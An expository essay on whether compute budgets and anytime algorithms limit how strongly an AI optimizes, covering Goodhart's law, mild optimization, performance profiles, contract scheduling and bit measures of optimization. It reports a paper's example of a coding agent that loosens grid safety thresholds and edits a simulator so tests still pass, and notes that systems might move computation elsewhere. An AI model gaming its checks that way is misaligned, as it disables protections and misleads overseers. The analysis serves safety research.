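# Compute budgets and anytime algorithms as limits on how strongly an AI optimizes

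## What a compute budget is supposed to limit

A compute budget is a cap, fixed in advance, on the steps, tokens, search nodes or time that an AI system may use to choose an output. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes; search nodes are the partial plans that a search program examines while building a complete one.) Engineers set such caps mainly to control cost and delay. The caps might also make an AI system safer, because a system with little computation might choose an ordinary plan without finding the strange and damaging ones that a more thorough search would find.

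### Planners and their scores

A planner is a program that generates candidate plans, scores them against an objective and picks one, usually the highest-scoring one. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls this the standard model of AI, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine finds actions that achieve it. Route-finding for satellite navigation works this way, and so did Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Such programs face far more action sequences than they can examine, so the engineering problem is to find good ones quickly.

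Suppose a planner has to route a van carrying five parcels to five addresses. Each plan sets the order of the stops and the speed on each leg, and the planner ranks plans from shortest driving time to longest. Driving time is a proxy, a score that only approximates what people want. The delivery firm also wants the driver to be safe, the fuel bill to be modest and the parcels to arrive intact, but the score includes none of these. Among the plans a human dispatcher would think of, those with shorter driving times probably are better overall, but the plan with the best score takes every corner as fast as the van can without losing grip.

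This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure that tracks what people want under ordinary conditions to stop tracking it once someone selects for the measure itself. The British economist Charles Goodhart expressed the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, described how it applies to planners. When the objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care a great deal about one of those variables. He compared the result to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp. In the van's case, the neglected variable is the safety margin. Giving up a little safety saves a few seconds without any penalty in the score, so the trade stays worthwhile until no margin is left.

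In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this. Their model describes the world by a number of attributes. The proxy covers only some of them, and it rises continuously and strictly with each one it covers. If optimization converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. As with the van, attributes compete for limited resources, so any resources still going to a missing attribute could instead raise one that the proxy rewards. The theorem applies only at convergence, so it doesn't establish how close a planner gets to that point before a compute cap stops it.

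The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* adds a qualification to Russell's remark. The remark is likely to hold when the system pushes some variable to a maximum or minimum that would not arise naturally, but it may not hold if the variables only have to take plausible values. For example, a van that only has to finish by noon can do so at an ordinary speed.

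*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that patching a flawed score will not be enough. Its example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can forbid both moves after noticing them, but there are too many possible failures to list.

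The argument gives a lower bound on how much information about people's true preferences a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can maximize it safely. The bound is the product of two factors. One grows with the number of bits needed to single out a safe outcome. The other is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer has to specify, since any particular outcome will probably be unattainable and the agent will then need a fallback. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest perhaps millions or billions of outcomes, each perhaps taking terabytes to describe. Those figures depend on assuming that the value of one outcome can't be inferred from the value of another. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by letting the agent generalize perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes, but not at all between clusters. In the special case they work through, the number stays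 just as large. Human preferences presumably have more structure than that, so the figures are better treated as an illustration of the difficulty than as an estimate.

### Painting one car pink

If the score will always be somewhat wrong, one response is to rely on it less. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, rather than pushing for the best attainable score. The reference page *Mild optimization* on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, gives the usual example, in which someone asks a powerful AI system to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car and stops, whereas a harder optimizer might fill galaxies with pink cars.

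A system may keep painting after the first car even when a second pink car would add nothing to its score. Suppose the score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The system cannot be certain that the first car is pink, and it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. Another coat of paint or another painted car raises the probability slightly. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues make the same point in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* with a system instructed to produce only 1,000 paperclips, which uses every resource it has to make sure that there really are 1,000 and that its sensors had no faults. The van that only had to finish by noon can have the same problem if its planner maximizes the probability of finishing by noon.

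A cruder rule is to satisfice, accepting any plan above a threshold, say a 0.95 chance of one pink car. This permits a mild plan but doesn't require one, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance also meets the threshold. The plan chosen depends on the order in which the system considers them. Taylor and colleagues imagine a clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many as physics allows, which would meet the requirement. Building a second, less restrained optimizer to do the work might also meet it. Adding a penalty for side effects moves the problem to the penalty, since a system can minimize the measured side effects just as intensely and exploit any flaw in the measure.

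Thresholds and penalties change an AI's goal or its rule for accepting a plan, while a compute budget leaves both unchanged and limits the search for plans.

### Little time to think

The intuition behind a compute budget is that a system with little time to think cannot optimize very hard. A person with ten seconds to choose a chess move usually plays a sensible, familiar one, because a deep sacrifice takes longer to see. Extreme plans seem to take longer to find too. A dispatcher would think of the van's ordinary route almost at once, but would need much longer to work out that faking a road closure would clear the high street. If AI planners resemble people in this respect, cutting the search short should produce a decent, ordinary plan.

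Taylor and three colleagues offered the main precedents for this idea in their research agenda. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where all four worked, announced the agenda in *New paper* on 27 July 2016. Mild optimization is the seventh of the agenda's eight topics, and its section covers how to design systems that do not optimize more than they have to.

The agenda's first precedent is early stopping. A learning algorithm that trains for too long on a fixed set of examples begins to fit quirks of those examples, and its accuracy on new ones gets worse. Engineers therefore stop training before the score on the training examples peaks. Accuracy on the training set is a proxy for accuracy in general, so this is a small, well-understood case in which optimizing the proxy less improves the result it stands for. Taylor and colleagues call it "ad-hoc mild optimization". However,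 early stopping limits only training, and a trained system may still plan for as long as its operator likes.

Computer games are a closer comparison to a planner. A chess program at full strength would easily beat most people who buy it, so developers often restrict its search depth, the number of moves it looks ahead. Taylor and colleagues interpret this as a way to handle a goal that is hard to write down, which is to challenge the human player, but not too much. The program still scores positions by how good they are for its own side, but the weaker search produces the behaviour the developers want. A compute budget would have to achieve the same thing in general. A real-world planner, though, has many more possible actions than a chess program, which can only make legal moves.

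The agenda also notes that many AI systems of 2016 were mild optimizers simply because they lacked resources and capabilities, and that relying on this would get harder as systems improved. This gives the intuition some support, since scarcity apparently did keep those systems mild. But the remark groups resources with capabilities. A budget can make computation scarce again when the system makes a choice, while leaving in place everything the system learned in training.

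Toward the end of the section, Taylor and colleagues come close to proposing that designers tune a system's capabilities until it can achieve only good-enough results. They add that someone must first find out how to build systems that do not modify themselves or move their computation elsewhere. The idea looks even more doubtful in light of their introduction, where they write that solutions should count as unsatisfactory in the long term if they depend critically on a system's inability to come up with a particular strategy. A budget that works by preventing the system from finding a bad plan seems to be such a solution.

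Later work has strengthened the case for some limit without settling what the limit should be. Marklund and colleagues compare a capable maximizer with an "uninformed" policy, such as the output of a randomly initialized network, which is useless but mostly harmless. Their agent maximizes λ times its expected proxy reward, minus a penalty that grows as its choices depart from the best uninformed policies, so λ represents optimization pressure. They show that, under a weak condition, there is some proxy and some λ above zero at which the agent does better than the uninformed policy, however few bits the designer can convey. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, establishes that a good setting exists for some proxy, but it does not help a designer who already has a proxy choose λ. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the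 point at which a proxy breaks down, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization as a matter of principle.

The parameter λ controls how far the agent's behaviour may move from a harmless default, whereas a cap on tokens or seconds controls how much work goes into choosing that behaviour. Marklund and colleagues do count early stopping among the practical ways to constrain capability, because it limits what the agent learns about its environment. They add that any such constraint also limits the value the system can produce.

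### What the budget counts

The van example shows how the usual units of a budget differ. Leaving speed aside, the van can make its five stops in 120 possible orders. A program that builds routes one stop at a time would open 325 nodes to cover them all: 5 routes of one stop, 20 of two, 60 of three, 120 of four and 120 complete ones. The caps and speeds below are invented for illustration.

| Unit | One unit, for the van | Example cap | What the cap allows |
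|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Swap two stops, rescore the route, keep the better version | 30 steps | 30 attempted improvements to one starting route |
| Search nodes | Open one partial or complete route | 25 nodes | Every route of one or two stops, or five complete routes with different first stops |
| Tokens | One piece of text from a language model | 1,000 tokens | 25 routes at 40 tokens each, or one route after a long discussion of the map |
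| Wall-clock time | One millisecond | 50 milliseconds | 50 complete routes at one per millisecond, or all 120 on a machine ten times as fast |

The same cap can allow quite different searches. With 25 nodes, one program examines every opening but never reaches the end of a round, while another follows five rounds to the end and ignores the rest. The first program is using the chess developers' depth limit, set to two.

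Researchers who run AI agents under budgets face the same difficulty. *VeRO* (2026) describes a test environment in which one AI agent improves another, and the budget limits how many times the first agent may evaluate the second on a full set of problems. The paper acknowledges that two optimizers with equal counts may differ substantially in total compute, and it recommends adding limits on tokens, elapsed time and cost. *AGL-SKILL* (2026) sets a budget of $5, $10 or $25 a run, and a run ends when the optimizer chooses to stop or the money runs out. A budget in dollars measures different kinds of work in the same unit, but $25 buys more computation after a price cut. In *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026), a language model that looks up information to answer a question has two caps, one on tool calls and one on output tokens. It has to choose each search before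 it knows exactly how many tokens the search will use.

### Three claims

The intuition that having little time to think limits how strongly an AI optimizes mixes three claims of very different strength. Here, A denotes a searcher, meaning a planner together with its search method, and b denotes its budget.

1. **A budget bounds cost.** Whatever A does, it spends no more than b on choosing its output.
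2. **A smaller budget weakens a given searcher.** Keep A the same and lower b, and on average A finds plans with lower scores.
3. **A budget sets a ceiling on extremity for every searcher.** Keep b the same, and there is some level of extremity that no searcher can exceed, however it works.

The second claim holds only on average. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes the best proxy score within reach, which never falls as the budget grows, from the progress of a practical search, which need not improve at every iteration. The claim also doesn't specify how much weaker the searcher becomes, which depends on its performance profile, the curve of expected quality against computing time. This curve may be steep in one place and nearly flat in another.

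The third claim holds the budget fixed and varies the searcher. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) defines an automated research system as a device that returns the course of action that scores best on a proxy, among those it can reach within its budget. In this definition, the set of reachable courses of action depends on both the budget and the system. The second claim concerns how that set changes when only the budget changes. The third claim holds only if the budget alone keeps extreme plans out of the set, whichever system is searching.

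A plan can be extreme in its score, in its improbability (which researchers measure in bits), or in its effects on things the objective ignores. Limiting one of these does not necessarily limit the others. For example, a route through a school playground may be only four seconds faster than the next-best route, a small gain in score, but do far more harm.

An accountant needs only the first claim. If the second is true, an engineer could test one planner at several budgets and choose a setting that gives tolerable plans, but would have to repeat the tests after replacing the planner. If the third is true, a regulator could set a single limit in tokens or seconds and apply it to systems that nobody has examined.

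## Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

Researchers began to study performance profiles in the late 1980s, for robots and medical programs that had to act before they could finish computing.

### The right answer too late

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that stands beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and somebody behind it puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals. The robot has to identify each object after it clears the partition and before it reaches the end of the belt, then push a button that sends it to the right bin. The longer the robot analyses its image of an object, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. But the time available varies, because the belt may speed up or several objects may arrive close together.

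Computer scientists traditionally asked whether an algorithm's answer is correct and how long the algorithm takes to finish. Dean and Boddy objected that in planning, "having the right answer too late is tantamount to not having it at all". A program that needs a full second to process each object on a conveyor belt, and has no answer before then, is useless whenever the belt allows only 0.9 seconds. They wanted algorithms that return some answer whenever they are stopped, give better answers with more time, and can be suspended and resumed by a scheduler with little overhead. They named these anytime algorithms.

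A year earlier, Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, had described the same problem in medicine. In his example, a program monitoring an intensive-care patient whose breathing is getting worse must decide whether to start a costly treatment. The decision depends on the probability that the patient has a certain condition. Calculating such probabilities exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. A program can instead estimate the probability by random simulation, which gives a rough figure early and a more precise one later. Horvitz wanted the value of a program's answers to decline smoothly as its time ran short, which he called graceful degradation.

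Dean, Boddy and Horvitz wanted to get as much quality as possible out of very little time. Hoping that a small budget will keep a planner mild therefore means relying on the loss of performance that their research tries to reduce.

### A profile for the van

An anytime algorithm takes a problem and a computing time t and returns an answer of some quality q. Its performance profile Q(t) is the expected quality after time t, averaged over a class of problems and over any random choices the algorithm makes. Quality can be measured in different ways. *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) mentions the certainty that a result is correct, its closeness to the exact answer, and its level of detail. For a planner, the obvious measure is the score it already uses to rank plans.

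The probabilistic profile, Pr(q | t), gives the probability that the answer has quality q at time t. It contains more information than the expected profile, Q(t), which is the sum of q × Pr(q | t) over all values of q. Engineers usually estimate both by running the algorithm on many sample problems and recording the quality of its answers at several times.

Suppose the delivery firm's planner runs while the van waits in the yard. A route's quality is the number of driving minutes it saves over the dispatcher's usual route. For simplicity, a route can save only 0, 5, 10 or 20 minutes. The numbers below are made up.

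| Planning time | Pr(saves 0) | Pr(saves 5) | Pr(saves 10) | Pr(saves 20) | Expected saving | Saving minus waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 2.65 |
| 2 minutes | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 5.70 | 3.70 |
| 3 minutes | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 6.95 | 3.95 |
| 4 minutes | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 7.80 | 3.80 |
| 6 minutes | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 8.75 | 2.75 |

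Each minute of planning delays the van by a minute, so the firm should stop the planner after three minutes, when the expected saving minus the delay is highest. The third minute of planning adds 1.25 minutes to the expected saving, but the fourth adds only 0.85, which is less than the minute of delay it causes. If a customer is waiting and each minute of delay counts double, the best stopping time drops to two minutes. If the van isn't due to leave for another hour, planning during that time doesn't delay it, so the planner may as well use the whole hour.

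Horvitz made the same kind of calculation for the intensive-care patient. He multiplied the value of the answer by a discount factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes, and the product peaks at a particular moment. He then added a cruder method, which reasons with only the most important links between symptoms and diseases. It improves faster than simulation at first but gains less in the long run. Simulation reaches the higher peak when the patient is fairly stable, but the cruder method does when the patient's oxygen level drops and delay becomes more harmful. A stored default rule is available almost immediately, but extra time doesn't improve it. A well-designed program may thus respond to a shorter deadline by switching methods, so its behaviour at a small budget need not be an unfinished version of its behaviour at a large one.

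In these calculations, the only reason to stop is the loss caused by waiting. Later work on the value of computation refined the comparison between that loss and the gain from computing further, but an unusually high-scoring plan still counts simply as a better plan.

Zilberstein also defined a conditional performance profile, which gives expected output quality as a function of computing time and input quality. The van's planner would have one curve with live traffic data and a lower one with last week's. These profiles are especially useful when one anytime algorithm passes its result to another, because the designer then has to divide the time between them. Zilberstein worked through a case with two algorithms whose output qualities add together, with profiles 1 − e^(−λ₁t) and 1 − e^(−λ₂t). The best division of a total time t gives (ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂t)/(λ₁ + λ₂) to the first algorithm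 and the rest to the second. With this division, a little more time would improve the output of either algorithm by the same amount.

Suppose a route finder has a rate of 1 and a slower module, which checks routes for hazards, has a rate of 0.5, with time in seconds. Given four seconds, the route finder should get about 1.8 and the checker 2.2. Given one second, the route finder should get 0.8 and the checker 0.2. Below about 0.7 seconds, the checker should get nothing. Cutting the budget in a system like this would produce routes with fewer checks, which isn't what people mean by mild optimization.

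### Seven desirable properties

In his 1996 survey for *AI Magazine*, *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, Zilberstein listed seven properties that designers should look for:

- Measurable quality: it is possible to determine precisely how good an approximate result is.
- Recognizable quality: the program can determine this cheaply while it runs.
- Monotonicity: quality never falls as computing time or input quality rises.
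- Consistency: quality is closely related to computing time and input quality, so that similar runs give similar results.
- Diminishing returns: computation improves the result more at the start than later on.
- Interruptibility: a user can stop the algorithm at any moment and get an answer.
- Preemptability: a scheduler can suspend the algorithm and resume it with little overhead.

A result's quality can be measurable without being recognizable. For example, an examiner with an answer key can determine whether a program has solved a maths problem, but the program may be unable to. The van's planner can recognize the quality of its routes because it can compute the driving time of any route it considers.

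Monotonicity is the formal version of the claim that a smaller budget weakens a given searcher. A program that can determine the quality of its results can guarantee monotonicity by returning the best result so far instead of the latest. This guarantee applies only to the score that the program uses to compare results.

Diminishing returns is a stronger assumption, and Dean and Boddy did not treat it as universal. They described five classes of performance profile. The broadest requires only that quality never falls. In the one-shot class, quality is zero until a certain time and constant afterwards. In two more, quality rises linearly, either without limit or up to a maximum. In the last, diminishing returns, the slope never increases, so the linear profiles are special cases of it.

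Dean and Boddy had a practical reason to prefer profiles with diminishing returns. When several objects are on the belt, the robot has to decide which one to analyse. Their scheduler works backwards from the last deadline and gives each small slice of time to the object whose profile is steepest at that point. This works when returns diminish, because a profile that has flattened out will not become steep again. A one-shot profile has zero slope until its jump, so the scheduler might never give any time to an object with that profile, even if a slightly longer analysis would identify it.

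### Contracts of length 1, 2, 4 and 8

Russell and Zilberstein's 1991 paper *Composing Real-Time Systems* distinguishes algorithms by whether their compute budget must be known in advance. An interruptible algorithm can give an answer whenever someone stops it. A contract algorithm must be given its running time before it starts, and it may have nothing useful to return if someone stops it before that time is up.

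Hill climbing, which keeps making small improvements to one solution, is interruptible. A van planner that builds every route one stop at a time is a contract algorithm. If it is set to open all 325 nodes and someone stops it after 85, it has every partial route of up to three stops but no complete route. Contract algorithms are often easier to design, so a general way of making them interruptible is useful.

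Russell and Zilberstein's method runs the contract algorithm repeatedly, with running times of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and returns the result of the longest finished run when interrupted. The worst moment to interrupt is just before a run finishes, because nearly all of that run's time has been used but its result isn't available yet.

| Length of current run | Time when it finishes | Longest run finished before that | Elapsed time divided by that length |
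|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

In general, just before a run of length 2^k finishes, the elapsed time is almost 2^(k+1) − 1 and the longest finished run has length 2^(k−1). Their ratio is just under 4 − 1/2^(k−1), which approaches four as k grows but never reaches it. The interruptible version is therefore always at least as good as a contract run planned in advance for a quarter of the elapsed time. Researchers call this worst-case factor the acceleration ratio, because a machine that many times faster would make up for not knowing the deadline.

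Doubling the length of each run gives the lowest ratio. If each run is b times as long as the last, the ratio approaches b²/(b − 1), which is 4 when b is 2 and 4.5 when b is either 1.5 or 3. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, studied the best sequence of contracts, both with and without statistical information about the deadline. They proved that without such information, no sequence of runs on one processor has a ratio below 4, even if the lengths follow no regular pattern.

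*Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) gives a proof that covers any number of processors. For one processor, it goes roughly as follows. Let G(k) be the time at which run k finishes, so run k has length G(k) − G(k−1). If the schedule has acceleration ratio R, then G(k+1) is at most R times that length. Let x be G(k)/G(k−1), the factor by which elapsed time grew over run k. Dividing the bound by G(k) shows that the next growth factor is at most R(1 − 1/x). If R is below four, this is always less than x, so the growth factors keep shrinking. They cannot fall below one, so they must approach a limit. At that limit, x would have to be at most R(1 − 1/x), which is impossible when R is below four.

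With m processors, Bernstein and colleagues make each run (m+1)^(1/m) times as long as the previous one and assign the runs to the processors in rotation. The ratio becomes (m+1)^((m+1)/m)/m, and they prove that no schedule achieves a lower ratio. It is 4 for one processor, about 2.6 for two, 1.87 for four and 1.27 for sixteen, and it approaches 1 as m grows.

The penalty is larger when the system must work on several problems without knowing which one the user will ask about. López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel (2014), in *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving*, proved that the best possible ratio for n problems on m processors is (n/m) × ((m+n)/n)^((m+n)/m). For two problems on one processor, that is 6.75. An earlier schedule had already achieved this ratio, but researchers had proved it optimal only among schedules that rotate through the problems with ever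 longer runs.

These results show that hiding a planner's deadline would do little to weaken it. On a single problem, a planner that makes each run twice as long as the last loses at most a factor of four in time. It loses much less if it can use many processors, and a cap on clock time doesn't prevent that. The resulting loss of quality depends on the performance profile. In the van's table, going from four minutes to one cuts the expected saving from 7.80 minutes to 3.65, but a planner on the flat part of its curve would lose little. The guarantee also assumes that more time never makes the result worse.

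### Cutting off a language model

A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers has something like a performance profile, with tokens in place of seconds. Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, measured such profiles for seven models. They let each model reason at length, cut the reasoning off at checkpoints, and asked the model to answer from the reasoning up to that point. The checkpoints ran from 100 to 800 tokens for trip planning and from 200 to 1,600 for competition mathematics (AIME 2024) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The score was the share of constraints the itinerary satisfied, such as the number of days in each city, for trip planning, and the share of correct answers for mathematics and science.

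To reduce each curve to one number, Zhang and colleagues defined the Anytime Index. At each checkpoint they take the best score reached so far, then calculate the area under the resulting curve and divide it by the largest possible area:

Anytime Index = Σ ½(B_i + B_(i+1)) × (b_(i+1) − b_i) / ((b_T − b_1) × Q_max)

Here b_i is the token budget at checkpoint i, b_1 and b_T are the smallest and largest budgets, B_i is the best score at any budget up to b_i, and Q_max is the highest score that any method reaches. A model that finds good answers early has a higher index than one that finds them only at the end, even if their final scores are equal. The index estimates how well a model will do when the user doesn't know its token budget in advance.

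The index uses the best score so far, so it doesn't show any later decline. Suppose a model scores 40%, 60% and 50% at 100, 200 and 300 tokens, and Q_max is 80%. The formula counts the last score as 60% and gives an index of 0.69, the same as for a model that scored 40%, 60% and 60%.

Scores seem to have often fallen as the budget grew in the experiment. With ordinary prompting, the score at the largest budget was lower than the average over all budgets in 11 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark, which can only happen if the score fell at some point. Some of the gaps are small enough to be noise, but GPT-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, averaged 43.5% on the science questions and scored 28.4% at the largest budget. Its Anytime Index, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 58.2. These models lack Zilberstein's monotonicity, and they cannot restore it by keeping their best answer so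 far because they cannot reliably recognize which answer is best.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve the profiles without retraining the models. They had each model generate many pieces of reasoning on a few sample problems, cut them to the same length, and scored the answers that followed. They then put contrasting pairs of good and bad reasoning into the prompt as examples. These lengthened the prompt, but the budget counts only reasoning tokens. For the larger model, GPT-oss-120B, the average trip-planning score over the eight budgets rose from 37.9% to 76.7% with no change to the model's weights or the limits on its reasoning. The gains were uneven, and the same model's index for mathematics fell from 54.4 to 52.9.

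Training can change a profile too. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (Rahman, Karim and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to solve mathematics problems under different token budgets. One is AnytimeReasoner (Qi and colleagues, 2025), which cuts off the model's reasoning at random lengths during training and rewards correct answers based on the reasoning that remains. A separately trained component writes the answers. This trains an interruptible algorithm, in the older terminology.

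Rahman and colleagues' own method, BACR, resembles a contract algorithm because the model receives its token budget as an input and can plan its reasoning to fit. Training budgets ranged from 256 to 4,096 tokens. They shrank for groups of problems the model had learned to solve and stayed larger for those it still failed. The reward also penalized additional reasoning that turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH, a set of competition problems.

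| Method | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step prompting | 38.1 | 45.3 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| AnytimeReasoner | 48.6 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 70.1 |
| BACR | 52.7 | 61.5 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

With BACR training, the model did as well with 512 tokens as the ordinarily prompted model did with 2,048. If a regulator had tested the original model and capped it at 512 tokens to limit its performance, this training would have cancelled the cap's effect. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the preprint contains slips, including a claim that 61.5% surpasses 62.4%, and Rahman and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves. But even AnytimeReasoner, the rival method, did better with 1,024 tokens than ordinary prompting did with 2,048.

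### One score, one algorithm, one kind of problem

A performance profile measures quality by the stated objective. In the van's table, saving ten minutes by ordering the stops better counts the same as saving ten minutes by speeding. Two planners could therefore have identical profiles but cause very different amounts of harm. The profile also will not show whether a planner's routes get more dangerous as it runs longer.

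A performance profile is also specific to one algorithm. If a planner saves an average of 3.65 minutes after a minute of computing, a better planner might save far more in the same time. A measured profile is therefore a lower bound on what a compute budget allows. An upper bound for every algorithm would require a proof that also covers algorithms nobody has written yet.

A performance profile also depends on the class of problems used to estimate it. A profile of the van's planner estimated in a city with a dense street grid is little help in predicting how the planner behaves in a mountain valley with two roads. Even within one class, performance varies widely between problems, and the average doesn't show this.

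Many algorithms have diminishing returns, so a planner on the flat part of its curve should gain little from a somewhat larger budget. But this is an observed regularity and not a law. A program that tries the combinations of a safe in order gains nothing until it reaches the right one. Rahman and colleagues tested a model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, on 24 very hard competition problems. It solved one with 1,024 tokens, three with 2,048 and five with 4,096, so doubling the smallest budget added two correct answers, when that budget had produced only one. With so few problems this could be luck, but it illustrates how a curve that looks flat at small budgets can rise later.

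Even a reliable average does not limit the result of any single run. Suppose the only way for the van to save 20 minutes is to drive down a pedestrian street. After one minute of planning, the expected saving is only 3.65 minutes, but one run in a hundred still returns the pedestrian route. A firm that plans 1,000 routes a day would get about 10 pedestrian routes with one minute of planning per route and about 30 with three.

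## How to measure the strength of optimization and the extremity of a plan

We can judge how strongly the planner optimized when it sent the van down the pedestrian street partly by how often such a route would turn up if nobody were trying to save time. If half the drivers in town use the street anyway, the planner has achieved very little.

### One in a million is 20 bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the four researchers behind MIRI's agenda on mild optimization, had turned this comparison into a number eight years before the agenda appeared. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, and again six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed ranking all possible outcomes by the system's own preferences. Let p be the share of them that rank at least as high as the outcome the system achieved. The strength of the optimization, in bits, is

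log₂(1/p)

If one in a million random outcomes would be at least as good, the result has about 20 bits of optimization, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Each further bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are as good. A logarithmic scale is convenient because this fraction is often tiny. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, since hardly any arrangements of its atoms would make a vehicle at all.

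If the planner finds the third-fastest of the van's 120 possible orders, p is 3/120 and the result has 5.3 bits. The fastest order has 6.9 bits, which is the most any planner can get by choosing an order, because p can't fall below 1/120.

Counting treats every order as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) instead uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some default action. The share p then becomes the probability, under that distribution, of doing at least as well. For a planner, a natural default is the reference distribution, which describes the plans that people or programs would produce if nothing selected plans by the objective.

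The table applies this, using invented probabilities, to the routes from the performance profile, which save 0, 5, 10 or 20 minutes. One reference distribution represents careful dispatchers, and the other represents a courier firm whose riders already cut through pedestrian streets.

| Route saves | Careful dispatchers do at least as well | Bits | Courier firm does at least as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
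| 0 minutes | always | 0 | always | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 1 time in 8 | 3 | 1 time in 2 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 1 time in 128 | 7 | 1 time in 4 | 2 |
| 20 minutes | 1 time in 8,192 | 13 | 1 time in 8 | 3 |

The pedestrian route scores 13 bits by one standard and 3 by the other, although the van drives down the same street in both cases.

If a planner's route varies from run to run, we can calculate its expected number of bits. Measured against the careful dispatchers, one minute of planning gives 0.49 × 3 + 0.10 × 7 + 0.01 × 13 = 2.3 bits on average, and six minutes gives 5.9. Both averages are far below the 13 bits of a run that returns the pedestrian route.

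### Tacos in the desert

The most common complaint about the measure is that it depends on a baseline. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same achievement scores far fewer bits in Berkeley. The reader thought finding the right default distribution was the whole problem, since it amounts to working out what makes some tasks harder than others.

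One difficulty is deciding which possibilities to include. Suppose the van's planner also chooses one of ten speeds for each of five legs. There are now 12 million plans, and the fastest order driven at top speed has 23.5 bits. The same journey has 6.9 bits if we describe it by its order alone.

Another reader defended the measure as expressing how surprising a result would be to someone who believed no optimizer was present, so it must depend on what that person expects. Yudkowsky's own account is similar, and he accepted the odd consequence that people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even ones a chimpanzee would never find, because their own minds produce such solutions without apparent effort.

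A surprisingly good outcome does not by itself show that an optimizer was at work. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader imagined knowing that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though the chance of doing that well without one is only 1 in 1,024.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests obtaining the baseline by putting a fixed reference agent in the same environment, perhaps one that never acts. In the van example, that agent would leave every parcel in the yard, so delivering even one would have a reference probability of zero and count as infinitely many bits. A human dispatcher is a more useful baseline if the worry is about strange plans, because the bits then measure how far a plan is from plans people have experience with. Because the number of bits depends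 on the baseline, a claim that a system is limited to ten bits means little without a stated baseline.

### Ranks without distances

The bit count depends only on how outcomes are ranked, not on how much better one is than another. Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, pointed out that an AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and that nobody need fear such an AI. One of his readers added an example in which scores run from 0 to 1 and half of all solutions score at least 0.99. One bit is then enough to reach 0.99, and the next hundred bits can add no more than 0.01.

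Ranks are also a poor basis for choosing between gambles. A certain saving of 10 minutes and an even chance of saving 0 or 20 have the same expected saving. Measured against the careful dispatchers, the certain saving gets 7 bits and the gamble gets an average of 6.5. The certain saving scores higher only because of how rare the routes are among those dispatchers, whatever the firm's attitude to risk.

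An obvious remedy is to use a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number reflecting how much the system values it. But utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change any choice, so it shouldn't change the strength of optimization either.

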